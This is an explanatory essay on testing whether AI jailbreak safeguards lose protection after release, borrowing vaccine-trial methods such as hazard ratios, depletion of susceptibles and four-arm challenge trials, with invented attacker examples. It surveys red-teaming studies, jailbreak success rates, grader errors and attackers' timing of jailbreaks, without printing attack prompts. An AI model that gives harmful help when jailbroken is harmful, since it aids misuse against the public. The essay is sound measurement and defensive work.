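# Testing whether an AI safeguard's protection fades after deployment, using methods from vaccine trials

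## Why a falling protection figure may not mean fading protection

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help its developer wants it to refuse, such as guidance on making a weapon. Developers try to prevent jailbreaks with several kinds of safeguards. Safety fine-tuning is extra training that makes a model more likely to decline harmful requests. Classifiers are separate programs that screen what a user sends or what the model sends back. A patch closes a specific weakness after someone has found it. None of these stops every attack, so developers and outside testers measure how much a safeguard stops. They also want to know whether it still stops as much six months after release.

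Suppose a new safeguard halves successful jailbreaks in its first month but cuts them by only a quarter in its second. The protection may have faded, or the safeguard may work exactly as before and the second month's attackers may differ from the first's. Vaccine researchers face the same ambiguity whenever a vaccine seems to wear off, and they have worked out its causes in some detail.

### How a trial measures protection

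A vaccine trial randomly assigns volunteers to receive either the vaccine or a placebo, an inert substitute, and researchers count the infections in each group, or arm. *Statistical assessment of Phase 3 trials* (Smith, 2014) gives vaccine efficacy as (p0 – p1)/p0, where p0 is the risk of disease in the placebo arm (cases divided by the number of people randomised to it) and p1 is the same risk in the vaccine arm. This equals one minus the ratio of the vaccine arm's risk to the placebo arm's.

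*A Simple and Powerful Test of Vaccine Waning* (Perényi, Janvin and Stensrud, 2025) reports data from a Chinese trial of a vaccine against the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*. In the first eight months, 36 children in the placebo arm and 10 in the vaccine arm caught the infection. The two arms had almost the same total follow-up time, so the ratio of infection rates is close to 10/36, or 0.28, and efficacy is about 72%.

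That 72% measures the vaccine's effect because the trial assigned children to receive it at random. Some children live in crowded homes and some resist the bacterium unusually well, but random assignment puts about the same share of each in both arms, making the arms what statisticians call exchangeable.

A developer could apply this design to AI by randomly assigning attackers (in practice, user accounts) to a patched arm with the new safeguard or a comparison arm with the old one. An attempt (a serious try at a jailbreak) corresponds to exposure to a germ, and a success (an attacker's first jailbreak) corresponds to a first infection. Efficacy is one minus the ratio of the success risk in the patched arm to that in the comparison arm.

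Random assignment balances the arms only at the time of assignment. To find out whether protection lasts, researchers compute efficacy again for a later period, by which time some participants have already had their first infection. They usually exclude those people and calculate the hazard, which is the proportion of participants still uninfected at the start of the period who become infected during it. Dividing the vaccine arm's hazard by the placebo arm's gives the hazard ratio, and researchers use one minus this ratio as the efficacy for that period. Perényi and colleagues open with an imaginary trial in which efficacy among the people still uninfected is 0.8 at one month and 0.6 at three months, and the imaginary researchers conclude that the vaccine has waned.

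Their conclusion does not follow, because the most easily infected people tend to leave the count first, and they leave faster from the arm with less protection. Epidemiologists call this depletion of susceptibles. After a few months, the placebo arm has lost many of its most vulnerable members, while the vaccine arm still has more of them. The later comparison is therefore between a hardier placebo group and a more vulnerable vaccine group.

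Perényi and colleagues give an extreme example involving HIV. A few people carry a gene variant that makes them immune to certain strains. Suppose everyone in a trial is exposed to such a strain within the first month, and the vaccine's efficacy that month is 80%. By the end of the month, everyone susceptible has been infected. The people still uninfected in the placebo arm are all immune by birth, while those in the vaccine arm are immune by birth or through the vaccine. If nobody's protection changes, no further infections occur in either arm. Perényi and colleagues score the later efficacy as zero, though strictly the ratio is zero divided by zero. Either way, the vaccine would show no benefit after the first month, even though it still protects as well as it did on the first day.

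The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán made the general argument in his 2010 commentary *The Hazards of Hazard Ratios*. *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies* (Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2025) summarises it for a harmful treatment. Unobserved differences in susceptibility alone can pull the hazard ratio towards 1 over time. They may even push it past 1, so that a treatment that is harmful throughout seems protective late in the trial.

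### Leaky and all-or-nothing protection

The hazard ratio's drift depends partly on how the protection works. Smith, Rodrigues and Fine distinguished two kinds of protection in 1984. *Heterogeneity in malaria exposure and vaccine response* (White, Griffin and colleagues, 2010) illustrates them with a vaccine that has 90% efficacy. The vaccine could block each infection with 90% probability in every vaccinated person, or it could protect 90% of vaccinated people completely and the other 10% not at all. Epidemiologists call the first kind leaky and the second all-or-nothing.

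A safeguard can resemble either a leaky vaccine or an all-or-nothing one. A classifier that misses some harmful requests more or less at random is leaky. It lowers the chance that each attempt succeeds, but a persistent attacker will probably get through eventually. A patch that blocks one technique is closer to all-or-nothing, because it stops attackers who know only that technique, however often they try, but not those who know others. Most real safeguards are presumably a mix of the two.

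All-or-nothing and leaky protection can also wane in different ways. In *Estimation of Waning Vaccine Efficacy*, Kanaan and Farrington (2002) model waning all-or-nothing protection as people losing full protection after different lengths of time. When leaky protection wanes, the risk to vaccinated people gradually rises relative to the risk to unvaccinated people. Neither kind wanes in the next two examples, which use invented attackers and numbers.

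### Example A: mixed skill, leaky protection

In a hypothetical trial, each arm has 10,000 attackers, who each make one attempt a month until they first succeed. A fifth are skilled and succeed with probability 0.60 a month against the old safeguard and 0.30 against the new one. The rest succeed with probability 0.02 a month against the old safeguard and 0.01 against the new one. The new safeguard halves every attacker's monthly chance of success, and this effect does not change over time.

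| | Comparison arm | Patched arm |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers counted in month 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Skilled attackers among them | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Successes in month 1 | 1,360 | 680 |
| Hazard in month 1 | 13.6% | 6.8% |
| Attackers counted in month 2 | 8,640 | 9,320 |
| Skilled attackers among them | 800 | 1,400 |
| Successes in month 2 | 637 | 499 |
| Hazard in month 2 | 7.4% | 5.4% |

In month 1, the hazard ratio is 0.50 and the estimated efficacy is 50%, which is correct. In month 2, the hazard ratio is 0.73 and the estimate drops to about 27%. It drops because 1,200 skilled attackers got past the old safeguard in month 1 and left the count, but only 600 got past the new one. Skilled attackers therefore make up 15% of the patched arm in month 2 and 9% of the comparison arm.

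The same arithmetic gives an efficacy of about 2% in month 3 and about minus 13% in month 4, when the new safeguard seems to help attackers. The reverse happens in Hernán's example, where a harmful treatment comes to look protective. The figure then recovers to about 42% by month 12, because the patched arm also runs out of skilled attackers. An analyst who saw only the first four months would probably withdraw the safeguard, even though its protection had not changed.

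The protection figure can fall in this way even if the safeguard works equally well against every attacker. In *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, Dumas and Stensrud (2025) construct a cancer trial in which the treatment halves the hazard both for patients with other illnesses and for patients without. The hazard ratio for all patients together still drifts away from 0.5 over the years, even though it stays at exactly 0.5 within each group.

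Example A is deliberately severe. Edlefsen (2014), in *Leaky Vaccines Protect Highly Exposed Recipients at a Lower Rate*, gives a milder example in which a leaky vaccine halves the risk of infection from each exposure. Five per cent of participants are at high risk, and about 36% of these become infected on placebo during the trial, against 4% of the others. The hazard ratio rises only from 0.50 to 0.527. When Edlefsen raises the high-risk group's rate to about one infecting exposure per person, the ratio ends 19% above its starting value, and at about three it ends 55% above. At still higher rates, the distortion shrinks. So the size of the error depends heavily on how quickly the most dangerous attackers get through, and a small group of very capable attackers is close to the worst case.

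Unrecorded infections, like differences in risk, can make protection appear to fall when it hasn't, as Lipsitch, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) explain in *Depletion-of-susceptibles bias in influenza vaccine waning studies*. People with these infections become immune for the season, but the study still counts them as susceptible, and more of them are in the unvaccinated group. Attackers who succeed without the developer noticing, and then stop trying, would distort a safeguard's figures in the same way.

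### Example B: fixed types, all-or-nothing protection

Now suppose that each attacker either can or cannot beat a given safeguard, however many times they try. Ten per cent can beat both the old safeguard and the new one, 30% can beat only the old one, and 60% can beat neither. Each month, half of the attackers still in the count make an attempt, regardless of who tried the month before.

Each arm starts with 10,000 attackers. In the comparison arm, 4,000 can succeed, and half of them try in month 1, producing 2,000 successes. In the patched arm, 1,000 can succeed and 500 do. The hazard ratio is 0.25, so efficacy is 75%. In month 2, the comparison arm has 8,000 attackers left, of whom 2,000 could succeed and 1,000 do, a hazard of 12.5%. The patched arm has 9,500 left, of whom 500 could succeed and 250 do, a hazard of 2.6%. The hazard ratio falls to 0.21 and efficacy rises to about 79%. Over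 more months, efficacy rises towards 83%, even though no individual attacker's chance of success has changed.

The rise comes entirely from the denominators. Successes halve in both arms between the two months, so the ratio of successes stays at 0.25. But the comparison arm has shrunk to 80% of its original size and the patched arm only to 95%. The month 2 hazard ratio is therefore 0.25 × 0.80/0.95, or 0.21. Any safeguard that works leaves more of its own arm in the count, so with fixed types, and with both arms attempting at the same pace, this factor is always below 1 and efficacy always seems to rise. (The test that Perényi and colleagues propose avoids the problem by dividing by everyone randomised.)

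The caption to one of Perényi and colleagues' diagrams gets the direction of the change wrong. It gives a decline in observed efficacy from 0.5 to about 0.41 for a population of fixed types with no waning, but the factor just given, which is derived correctly in their appendix, implies that efficacy rises. For efficacy to fall to 0.41, the hazard ratio would have to go from 0.50 to 0.59, a factor of 1.18. That could happen only if more people had escaped infection on placebo than on the vaccine.

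An apparent rise in protection can hide a real loss. Musta and Mooij (2025), in *Can we detect treatment effect waning from time-to-event data?*, note that under all-or-nothing protection the hazard ratio may hold steady while individuals' protection wanes. In Example B, a small loss is enough for this to happen. Suppose that at the start of month 2 the new safeguard stops working against about 94 of the 3,000 attackers whom it alone had been stopping. Half of them attempt, which adds about 47 successes to the 250. The hazard ratio is then 0.25 again, and the dashboard would show 75% protection in both months.

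### Which way the error runs

Nikas, Ahmed and Zarnitsyna (2023), in *Competing Heterogeneities in Vaccine Effectiveness Estimation*, give a formula that covers both examples. Let r_u and r_v be the average hazards among the unvaccinated and vaccinated people who are still uninfected, and let σ_u² and σ_v² be the variances of individual hazards within those groups. If each person's own hazard stays constant, the hazard ratio changes at the rate

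(σ_u² r_v – σ_v² r_u) / r_u².

Within any group, people with high hazards leave first, so the average hazard of those who remain falls, and it falls faster the more the members differ. Whether the hazard ratio rises or falls depends on which arm's average drops proportionally faster, which we can determine by comparing the variance of the hazards divided by their mean in each arm. In Example A, this quantity starts at 0.40 in the comparison arm and 0.20 in the patched arm, so the comparison arm's hazard drops faster and efficacy seems to fall. In Example B, it starts at 0.30 in the comparison arm and 0.45 in the patched arm, so efficacy seems to rise. The formula treats time as continuous and the examples use months, but both give the same direction of change.

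Differences in baseline risk tend to make protection look as if it is fading, while differences in how well the protection works tend to make it look as if it is growing. Nikas and colleagues simulated both together, using data on social contacts and antibody levels for respiratory infections. Baseline differences usually had the larger effect. Differences in vaccine response cancelled a median of 29% of that effect, with a range from under 10% to over 100%. For vaccines of this type, a false decline is therefore the more likely error. The data don't cover how skill varies among people who attack AI models or how unevenly a given patch protects against them, so it is still unclear which error is more likely for safeguards.

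Real trial data can be just as ambiguous. White and colleagues discuss a malaria vaccine trial in Mozambique where efficacy against a first bout of illness was 29.9% over the first six months, 16.8% over months 21 to 33 and 11.8% over months 33 to 45. They point out that the vaccine may or may not have waned, because uneven exposure to mosquito bites could also produce this pattern. If a fifth of the people receive four-fifths of the infectious bites, many of that fifth fall ill even when vaccinated, and the vaccine and control groups end up looking alike. The confidence intervals around the three figures also overlap widely, so the decline could be due to chance.

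A falling figure can still reflect a real loss of protection. *Waning in influenza vaccine effectiveness against influenza A(H1N1)pdm09-associated hospitalization in children* corrects its estimates for each group's probability of having stayed uninfected, and concludes that depletion probably had minimal impact on the waning it observed. That is plausible because hospitalisation is rare, so few people leave the count. With an AI safeguard, a much larger share of determined attackers may succeed early and leave the count, so the correction could matter a great deal.

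Cumulative measures, which keep everyone in the analysis and compare total successes since the start, do not show whether protection is waning. Dumas and Stensrud recommend such measures for judging treatments because they keep the randomised groups intact. But White and colleagues show that under leaky protection, cumulative efficacy falls towards zero over time even if the vaccine never weakens, because everyone eventually becomes infected. In Example A it falls from 50% after one month to 41% after two. Musta and Mooij construct one case in which the two arms' survival curves converge although nobody's protection wanes, and another in which the curves diverge although everybody's does.

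Janvin and Stensrud (2024), in *Quantification of vaccine waning as a challenge effect*, argue that early and late efficacy figures describe different groups, because the later figure covers only the people who have remained uninfected since the earlier one. The difference between the figures therefore doesn't measure an effect on a single population. They propose defining waning through a "challenge effect", the efficacy a trial would find if participants stayed unexposed until a chosen time and then all received the same exposure.

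## Deciding what is supposed to have declined

The challenge effect comes from a hypothetical trial that assigns each participant a treatment and a date of exposure to the pathogen. This design defines "waning" before anyone looks at the data. Most parts of the trial have an obvious counterpart in a test of an AI safeguard, but isolating participants does not, because a patch ages differently from a vaccine.

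### The four-arm trial

Researchers randomly assign each volunteer to the vaccine or the placebo. They then expose a random half of each group to the germ straight away. They keep the other half in isolation until a later date, then expose them in exactly the same way. For COVID-19, Janvin and Stensrud imagine using a pipette to put virus into the nose, in a dose typical of exposures outside the trial.

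Isolation prevents the depletion of vulnerable people that biases ordinary comparisons. Participants can't catch the infection before their planned exposure, so everyone assigned to the later date is still uninfected when it comes. As Perényi and colleagues explain, all four arms therefore have the same mix of vulnerable and hardy people when exposed.

Write a = 1 for the vaccine and a = 0 for the placebo. Write e₁ and e₂ for exposure at the early and the late date, with 1 for exposed and 0 for isolated. If P₁ and P₂ are the proportions who become infected after each date, the two challenge effects are

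VE₁ = 1 – P₁(a = 1, e₁ = 1) / P₁(a = 0, e₁ = 1)

VE₂ = 1 – P₂(a = 1, e₁ = 0, e₂ = 1) / P₂(a = 0, e₁ = 0, e₂ = 1)

The vaccine has waned if VE₁ is greater than VE₂. Musta and Mooij write the same formula for any date, assuming people are isolated until then. They point out that researchers have no agreed definition of waning, so this definition is a choice.

The challenge effect gives the right answers for the invented attackers in Examples A and B. If all 10,000 attackers in each arm of Example A waited until month 2 to make their first attempt, 1,360 would beat the old safeguard and 680 would beat the new one, so the challenge effect is 50% in month 2, as in month 1. In Example B, the hazard ratio did not show a small loss in month 2. If every attacker made an attempt, 4,000 would beat the old safeguard in either month, but the number beating the new one would rise from 1,000 in month 1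 to about 1,094 in month 2, so the challenge effect falls from 75% to just under 73%.

Vaccine researchers can seldom run this four-arm trial, because deliberately infecting people is usually unethical. Healthy volunteers face less risk, but they may not resemble the people who most need the vaccine. So researchers treat the four-arm trial as a target and ask how much an ordinary two-arm trial can reveal about it under further assumptions. An AI developer has more freedom, because it can pay testers to attack a model in a closed setting and ask half of them to wait. But paid testers may also differ from real attackers.

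Here is how such a trial might turn out, with invented numbers and 1,000 testers in each arm:

| | Attempt at release | Attempt six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Successes against the old safeguard | 400 | 400 |
| Successes against the new safeguard | 200 | 300 |
| Challenge effect | 50% | 25% |

By the definition, the new safeguard's protection has waned. But if successes against the old safeguard had also risen, from 400 to 600, the later challenge effect would be 1 – 300/600, or 50%. There would then be no waning under the definition, even though 50% more testers were getting past the new safeguard.

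This is rarely a problem for vaccine researchers, because a placebo has no active ingredient to wear off. Janvin and Stensrud rely on this in describing a simpler trial, in which everyone gets the vaccine and only the date of exposure varies. The risk after immediate exposure, divided by the risk after isolation, is below 1 if the vaccine has waned. In the safeguard trial this ratio is 200/300, or 0.67, regardless of whether the old safeguard changes. Unlike a placebo, an old safeguard provides protection that can also weaken, so a developer should publish the success rates in all four arms along with the challenge effects.

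### Translating the other parts

| Vaccine trial | Safeguard trial | What the developer must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Unit | Account, organisation, distinct attack or safeguard |
| Vaccine and placebo | Patched arm and comparison arm | Which older safeguard to compare with |
| Exposure | Attempt | Time, tools and number of tries |
| First infection | Success | What counts as harmful help, and who grades it |
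| Isolation | No attempts, or no public access | Whether to hold back attackers or the safeguard |
| Interval | Weeks or months | How long to count successes |

Accounts are the easiest unit to randomise, because the developer already controls what each one receives. But one person can hold several accounts, and may open another after a ban. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that checks users' identities to make this harder. Without such checks, the same attacker could end up in both arms. Randomising whole organisations keeps colleagues who share jailbreaks in the same arm, but leaves fewer units and a less precise estimate.

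A distinct attack can also be the unit. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, separate the reusable part of a jailbreak from the harmful request that someone attaches to it, so a thousand copies of one method can count as one attack. A stored attack doesn't change, and testers can run it against both safeguards on any date. But unless the analyst weights methods by use, a method used by one person counts as much as one used by thousands.

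Treating each safeguard as a unit suits the broader question of how long safeguards of a certain type usually last. Each release then gives only one time to first failure, so the developer needs many releases. For testing one patch, accounts are probably the best unit, grouped by organisation where the developer knows which one they belong to.

An attempt must be defined as carefully as the unit. Clymer and colleagues count a "misuse attempt" only when a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. At the other extreme, an attempt could mean sending one prompt once. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that changing the number and arrangement of tries reversed the ranking of two attack methods. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken this kind of mismatch to a medical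 study that compares three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another. They ask testers to specify what counts as success, which harmful goals the attackers pursue and what conditions the attackers work under. A test for waning must keep all of these the same on both dates.

A change of grader alone can produce an apparent decline. Nguyen and colleagues scored one type of attack with two graders. A simple keyword search gave a mean success rate of 96.0%, and a language model following detailed instructions gave 2.7%. Much smaller differences also matter. In another invented example, 40% of attackers beat the old safeguard and 20% beat the new one, so efficacy is 50%. A more lenient grader that also counts 5% of the failures as successes would report 43% and 24%, lowering efficacy to 44%. A developer who switched to that grader between the two dates would measure a decline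 even if protection had not changed.

The outcome can be an attacker's first success or the amount of harmful output. First success gives each attacker the same weight, but it treats someone who extracts one answer like someone who extracts a thousand. The amount of output captures that difference. Clymer and colleagues, for example, grade each response from 0 for no help to 1 for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. But a few heavy users can dominate the total, and outputs from the same account are not independent. First success is the better basis for a test of waning, with harmful output reported beside it.

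Janvin and Stensrud discuss a trade-off in choosing the length of the interval for vaccines. A longer late interval includes more infections, which makes the test more sensitive, but it also allows more time for the typical exposure to change and for people to be exposed repeatedly. Changes in exposure may be a bigger problem for safeguards, because attackers can change their methods within weeks.

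### Three clocks

A vaccine's protection can fade in each person after the injection, so vaccine researchers count time from then. For a safeguard, "six months later" can refer to any of three clocks. The account clock starts when an account first receives the safeguard. The public clock starts when the safeguard becomes available to anyone outside the company. The third clock is the calendar, which runs regardless of the safeguard.

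Suppose a patch goes public on 1 January, one account receives it that day, and another receives it on 1 April. On 1 July, the public clock shows six months for both accounts, while the account clocks show six months and three months. If protection depended only on the public clock, equally skilled attackers making their first attempt that day would do equally well from either account.

A patch served to everyone weakens mainly because attackers at large learn about it. Piet and colleagues describe how users discover jailbreaks, share them on social platforms and adopt the successful ones in large numbers. An attacker who has never used the patched model can benefit from these shared jailbreaks. The account clock still matters if attackers learn from their own failures, or if the safeguard responds to an account's history.

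Calendar time brings changes unrelated to knowledge of the patch, such as better attack tools or a new version of the underlying model. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) reports fortnightly tests in which nearly every attack on GPT-3.5 became less effective after an update. Updates can also make a model more vulnerable. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) records 620 confirmed harmful outputs from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1, although the later model faced half as many families of attack.

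Attackers may also choose when to use a jailbreak. The blog post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* models an attacker who can use a jailbreak now or save it for a more capable model. The chance that it still works halves every h months, and its value if it works grows by one unit every τ months, so waiting Δ months is worth 2^(–Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ). This is greatest at Δ = h/ln 2 – τ, or at zero if that number is negative. With the post's τ of 4.3 months and a half-life h of 12 months, the attacker does best by waiting about 13 months. If strong attackers behave this way and the safeguard works less well against them, early estimates of its protection will be too high, and later estimates will fall as these attackers arrive. The four-arm trial avoids this by assigning the date of each attempt.

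If every account receives a patch on the day it goes public, three measures of time advance together: time since the account received the patch, time since the patch became public, and calendar time. No analysis of that patch's results alone can separate their effects. Giving the patch to different accounts at different times separates time since an account received it from the other two. Separating time since the patch became public from calendar time requires a safeguard that attackers haven't been able to study.

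### Isolation as an unreleased safeguard

Keeping accounts from attempting jailbreaks for six months removes depletion, but their owners can still read about other people's jailbreaks. With vaccines, Janvin and Stensrud argue that one person's vaccination affects another's infection through exposure, so fixing everyone's exposure removes that effect. With safeguards, one attacker's success can also teach others to make stronger attempts. Holding back accounts therefore measures how well the safeguard works against everything attackers have learned by the later date. That is often what a developer wants to know, but it doesn't show how much of the loss of protection came from making the safeguard public.

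To find that out, the developer can isolate the safeguard instead. Janvin and Stensrud describe a variant of their trial in which exposure means entering a place where the germ circulates. Someone vaccinated before travelling there is isolated from the germ until they arrive. A safeguard that has not yet been released is isolated in a similar way.

A developer could build two safeguards of equal strength, randomly choose one to release, and keep the other private. Six months later, testers would attack both on the same day, with the same tools and amount of time. Both would face the latest attack methods, so the main difference between them would be the six months one had spent in public. If testers beat the public one more often, the gap estimates how much protection it lost through exposure to attackers.

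The hard part is making the two safeguards equivalent. They should block the same share of attacks at the start, yet differ enough that a weakness found in the public one doesn't automatically reveal a weakness in the private one. An exact copy would fail this condition, because any jailbreak for the original would work on the copy too. The comparison would then show little or no loss from publicity even if the loss was large. With only one pair, a gap between the two could also come from chance differences in their design, so the developer would need several pairs.

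Piet and colleagues' experiment shows how much protection a safeguard can lose without being released. They trained a jailbreak detector on the first month of a 2023 dataset and tested it on the following months. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months because the attacks changed. Attackers studying the detector caused none of the rise, since the researchers built it after the attacks had taken place. A developer who saw the same rise in a deployed detector might easily have blamed its release.

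### Survival analyses that count effort

Researchers studying AI safety have already used survival analysis, the statistics of how long it takes for an event to happen, but they have mostly measured effort rather than time since release.

In *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, Topol (2026) sent each of 60 harmful prompts to three small models up to ten times, with the same wording each time. Phi-3 Mini gave harmful help on 52% of the prompts, Llama 3.2 on 10% and Qwen3 on 7%. Phi-3 Mini's hazard fell over successive tries, and Topol suggests that its guardrails weaken during the first six. But repeating a prompt doesn't change the model. If the tries are independent, the hazard fell because of depletion again, since the easiest prompts tend to succeed first and are then no longer counted.

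*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) counts how many attack strategies a tester must try before an AI agent completes a harmful task. It uses hazard ratios to compare attacks in different languages, and gives each harmful goal its own baseline hazard. This keeps differences in difficulty between goals from distorting the comparison, though differences within a goal still can.

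Other studies measure time in conversation turns or model responses. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, count the conversation turns before a model abandons a correct answer, which is not a jailbreak. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, count the responses a model generates before an unsafe one appears. Davies uses working time instead, reporting in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for many harmful requests, rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months for some models. Testers still broke every system, so the success rate alone would have shown no improvement.

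These studies offer useful ways to define an attempt, but none of them measures time by how long a safeguard has been public. The word "durability" can also mislead, because *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* uses it to mean resistance to people retraining the model. Published work that applies vaccine-waning methods to AI safeguards is hard to find, though some may exist.

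### Original attacks, current attacks and harm

A claim that a safeguard has decayed may refer to its protection against the attacks that existed at its release, the attacks people use now, or the harm that follows. Protection can decline in one of these senses but not in another.

For the original attacks, the standard attempt is a fixed set of stored prompts, so a decline in protection beyond random variation in the model's responses means that the model, the safeguard or their settings have changed. Piet and colleagues' detector, for example, would flag the same first-month jailbreaks today as when they trained it, if it hasn't changed.

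For current attacks, the developer has to define the standard attempt by its conditions, such as one day of work with any public material. These conditions stay the same while the attacks improve. Janvin and Stensrud would be cautious about calling the resulting decline waning, because they require the dose of virus to be comparable on both dates. They cite a warning that a vaccine may appear to wane when the virus mutates into a resistant form, even if immunity has not faded. An unchanged patch has nothing that fades as immunity does, so nearly all of its decline comes from improved attacks, which correspond to a new strain. A developer can still use the four-arm trial to measure this loss, provided it states in the published result that the attacks were allowed to change.

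Real-world harm depends on more than whether an attacker succeeds. Musta and Mooij mention that COVID-19 vaccines seemed to lose some protection against infection while still protecting better against severe disease. Similarly, a safeguard could become less able to block attacks while still doing better at preventing harm. Clymer and colleagues estimate harm from how much time a safeguard adds to an attack and how much time attackers are willing to spend. A safeguard that anyone could beat with enough time may still prevent harm if most would-be attackers give up first.

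Harm can also grow while efficacy stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4% of attackers beat the old safeguard and 2% beat the new one, both at release and six months later, so the challenge effect is 50% on both dates. If the number of attackers facing the new safeguard grows from 1,000 to 5,000, successes rise from 20 to 100, and a more capable model may make each success more dangerous.

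## Replaying old and new attacks against stored model versions

An AI developer can copy a model, attack the copy in a sandbox (a closed test environment from which harmful output reaches nobody), delete the copy and start again. Vaccine researchers can rarely infect volunteers on purpose, and they can't return a volunteer to the state they were in before an infection. The developer can also run this year's attacks against last year's model, or the reverse. These replays help to separate the effects of changes in the attacks from the effects of changes in the system.

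### Building the grid

The developer first stores a snapshot, an unchanged version of the model with its safeguards and settings, at release and at each update. Settings belong in the snapshot because they affect how easily attackers can jailbreak the model. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, note that models are generally harder to jailbreak at higher reasoning levels, where they reason for longer before answering. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) warns that tests in a model's default state may miss weaknesses that appear in other states.

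Next, the developer collects dated sets of attacks, such as one from the month of release and one from six months later. It should date the attacks in every set by the same rule. Piet and colleagues worked from 188 archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks, and dated each jailbreak to the day its votes peaked. Those dates show when each jailbreak was most popular, so it may have been first used earlier. A developer can usually find earlier dates in its own logs.

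Logs also include attacks that failed, whereas people online mostly share jailbreaks that work. A set gathered online while the old safeguard was in service will therefore consist largely of attacks that beat it, which makes the old safeguard look weaker than it was and the new one's early efficacy look too high. Six months later, people are sharing attacks that beat the new safeguard, and measured efficacy drops partly because of how the developer collected the attacks.

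The developer then runs every set of attacks against every snapshot and against the old safeguard, attaching the same harmful requests to each attack. Testing three systems with two sets of 100 attacks, ten requests and ten tries at each combination produces 60,000 responses. This is feasible, since Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, made hundreds of thousands of attempts on three Anthropic models. Depletion cannot distort the results, because the developer keeps successful attacks in the set and runs them against every other system.

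Each attack needs several tries because models choose their words partly at random. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports scores for ten separate responses to each prompt, and for nearly one prompt in five they ranged from the lowest possible score to the highest. The developer should record the share of tries that succeed and keep the number of tries the same throughout. Counting an attack as successful if any try works would give a very different figure, because an attack that works 20% of the time has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten tries.

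A single grader should score all the outputs, preferably in one batch and without seeing their dates. If a better grader appears later, the developer can rescore the stored outputs from every cell of the grid. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends fixing the whole test procedure for a similar reason, because otherwise testers have trouble telling a change in a system's robustness from a change in how they measured it. The grader also has to read whole responses. When Franco read a sample of confirmed jailbreaks, about a fifth opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing and then supplied the harmful content.

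Even a fixed grader makes mistakes, and some can look like a change in protection. Timm and colleagues checked their automated grader against human labels on 600 responses. It missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as jailbreaks. If a grader misses the same share of jailbreaks for both safeguards, the misses cancel when the developer divides one success rate by the other, but they still lower the raw success rates. The grader missed 33% of jailbreaks in biology but only 11.4% in cybersecurity. If the true success rate were 30% in both fields, the measured rate would be about 27% for cybersecurity attacks and 20% for biology attacks, leaving false alarms aside. A shift in attackers' interests from cybersecurity to biology would therefore look like better protection.

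### Why a frozen system cannot wear out

Let p(a, s) be the probability that attack a succeeds against snapshot s. It depends on the attack's text, the model, the safeguards and the settings, but not on the date. If the developer runs the same attack on the same snapshot in January and July with the same grader, the two success rates can differ only by chance.

Protection against attackers as a group can still fall, because they change which attacks they use. If w_t(a) is the share of attempts at date t that use attack a, the overall success rate against the snapshot is

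P_t(s) = Σ w_t(a) × p(a, s),

where the sum runs over all attacks. For a frozen snapshot, only the shares can change. As an invented example, suppose a snapshot lets through 4% of attempts of a common type and 44% of attempts of a rarer type. If the rarer type grows from 15% of attempts to 50%, the overall success rate rises from 10% to 24%, although neither type has become any more effective.

If a stored version's measured protection declines by more than chance would explain, the attacks, the system or the measurement must have changed. To rule out a changed system, the developer has to make sure that it is frozen. A model that can search the live web is not frozen, nor is one whose instructions include today's date or whose safeguards respond to an account's history. The developer must switch these features off or feed in the same stored inputs each time. It can also rerun a small fixed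 set of attacks every month. If the success rate on that set changes by more than chance would explain, something in the system or the grader has changed.

Outsiders who test a hosted model can't be sure that it is frozen, even if its name stays the same. In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (also known as *JailbreakRadar*), Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) saw small fluctuations in GPT-3.5's results under the same version name and suspected unannounced updates. The fluctuations could also be random, because for most attacks they scored one response per prompt.

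### Dividing a decline between attacks and updates

In the next invented example, a developer has updated its system once since release. The table gives the success rates, with efficacy relative to the old safeguard in brackets.

| | Early attacks | Late attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Old safeguard | 40% | 40% |
| Original snapshot | 10% (75%) | 24% (40%) |
| Updated snapshot | 16% (60%) | 28% (30%) |

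Efficacy falls from 75% at release to 30% today, a loss of 45 percentage points. To see where the loss came from, the developer can change the attacks and the system one at a time. If the attacks change first, efficacy falls to 40%, and the update then lowers it to 30%, so the attacks account for 35 points and the update for 10. If the update comes first, efficacy falls to 60%, and the late attacks then lower it to 30%, so the attacks account for 30 points and the update for 15.

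Both calculations are correct. They differ because the update raises the success rate of early attacks by 6 percentage points but that of late attacks by only 4. Late attacks already succeeded more often against the original snapshot, which probably left fewer for the update to let through.

The developer could average the two answers, giving 32.5 points for the attacks and 12.5 for the update, but a decision usually depends on one or the other. A developer deciding whether to withdraw the update is now facing the late attacks, so the relevant loss is 10 points. For judging whether the update was a mistake when it shipped, the relevant loss is the 15 points found with the early attacks.

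The order has a larger effect if the developer works with ratios. The ratio of the success rate against the new safeguard to the rate against the old one rises from 0.25 to 0.70, a factor of 2.8. Changing the attacks first gives a factor of 2.4 for the attacks and 1.17 for the update. Changing the system first gives 1.75 for the attacks and 1.6 for the update, which makes the two look about equally important. If the developer publishes all six success rates, readers can do either calculation.

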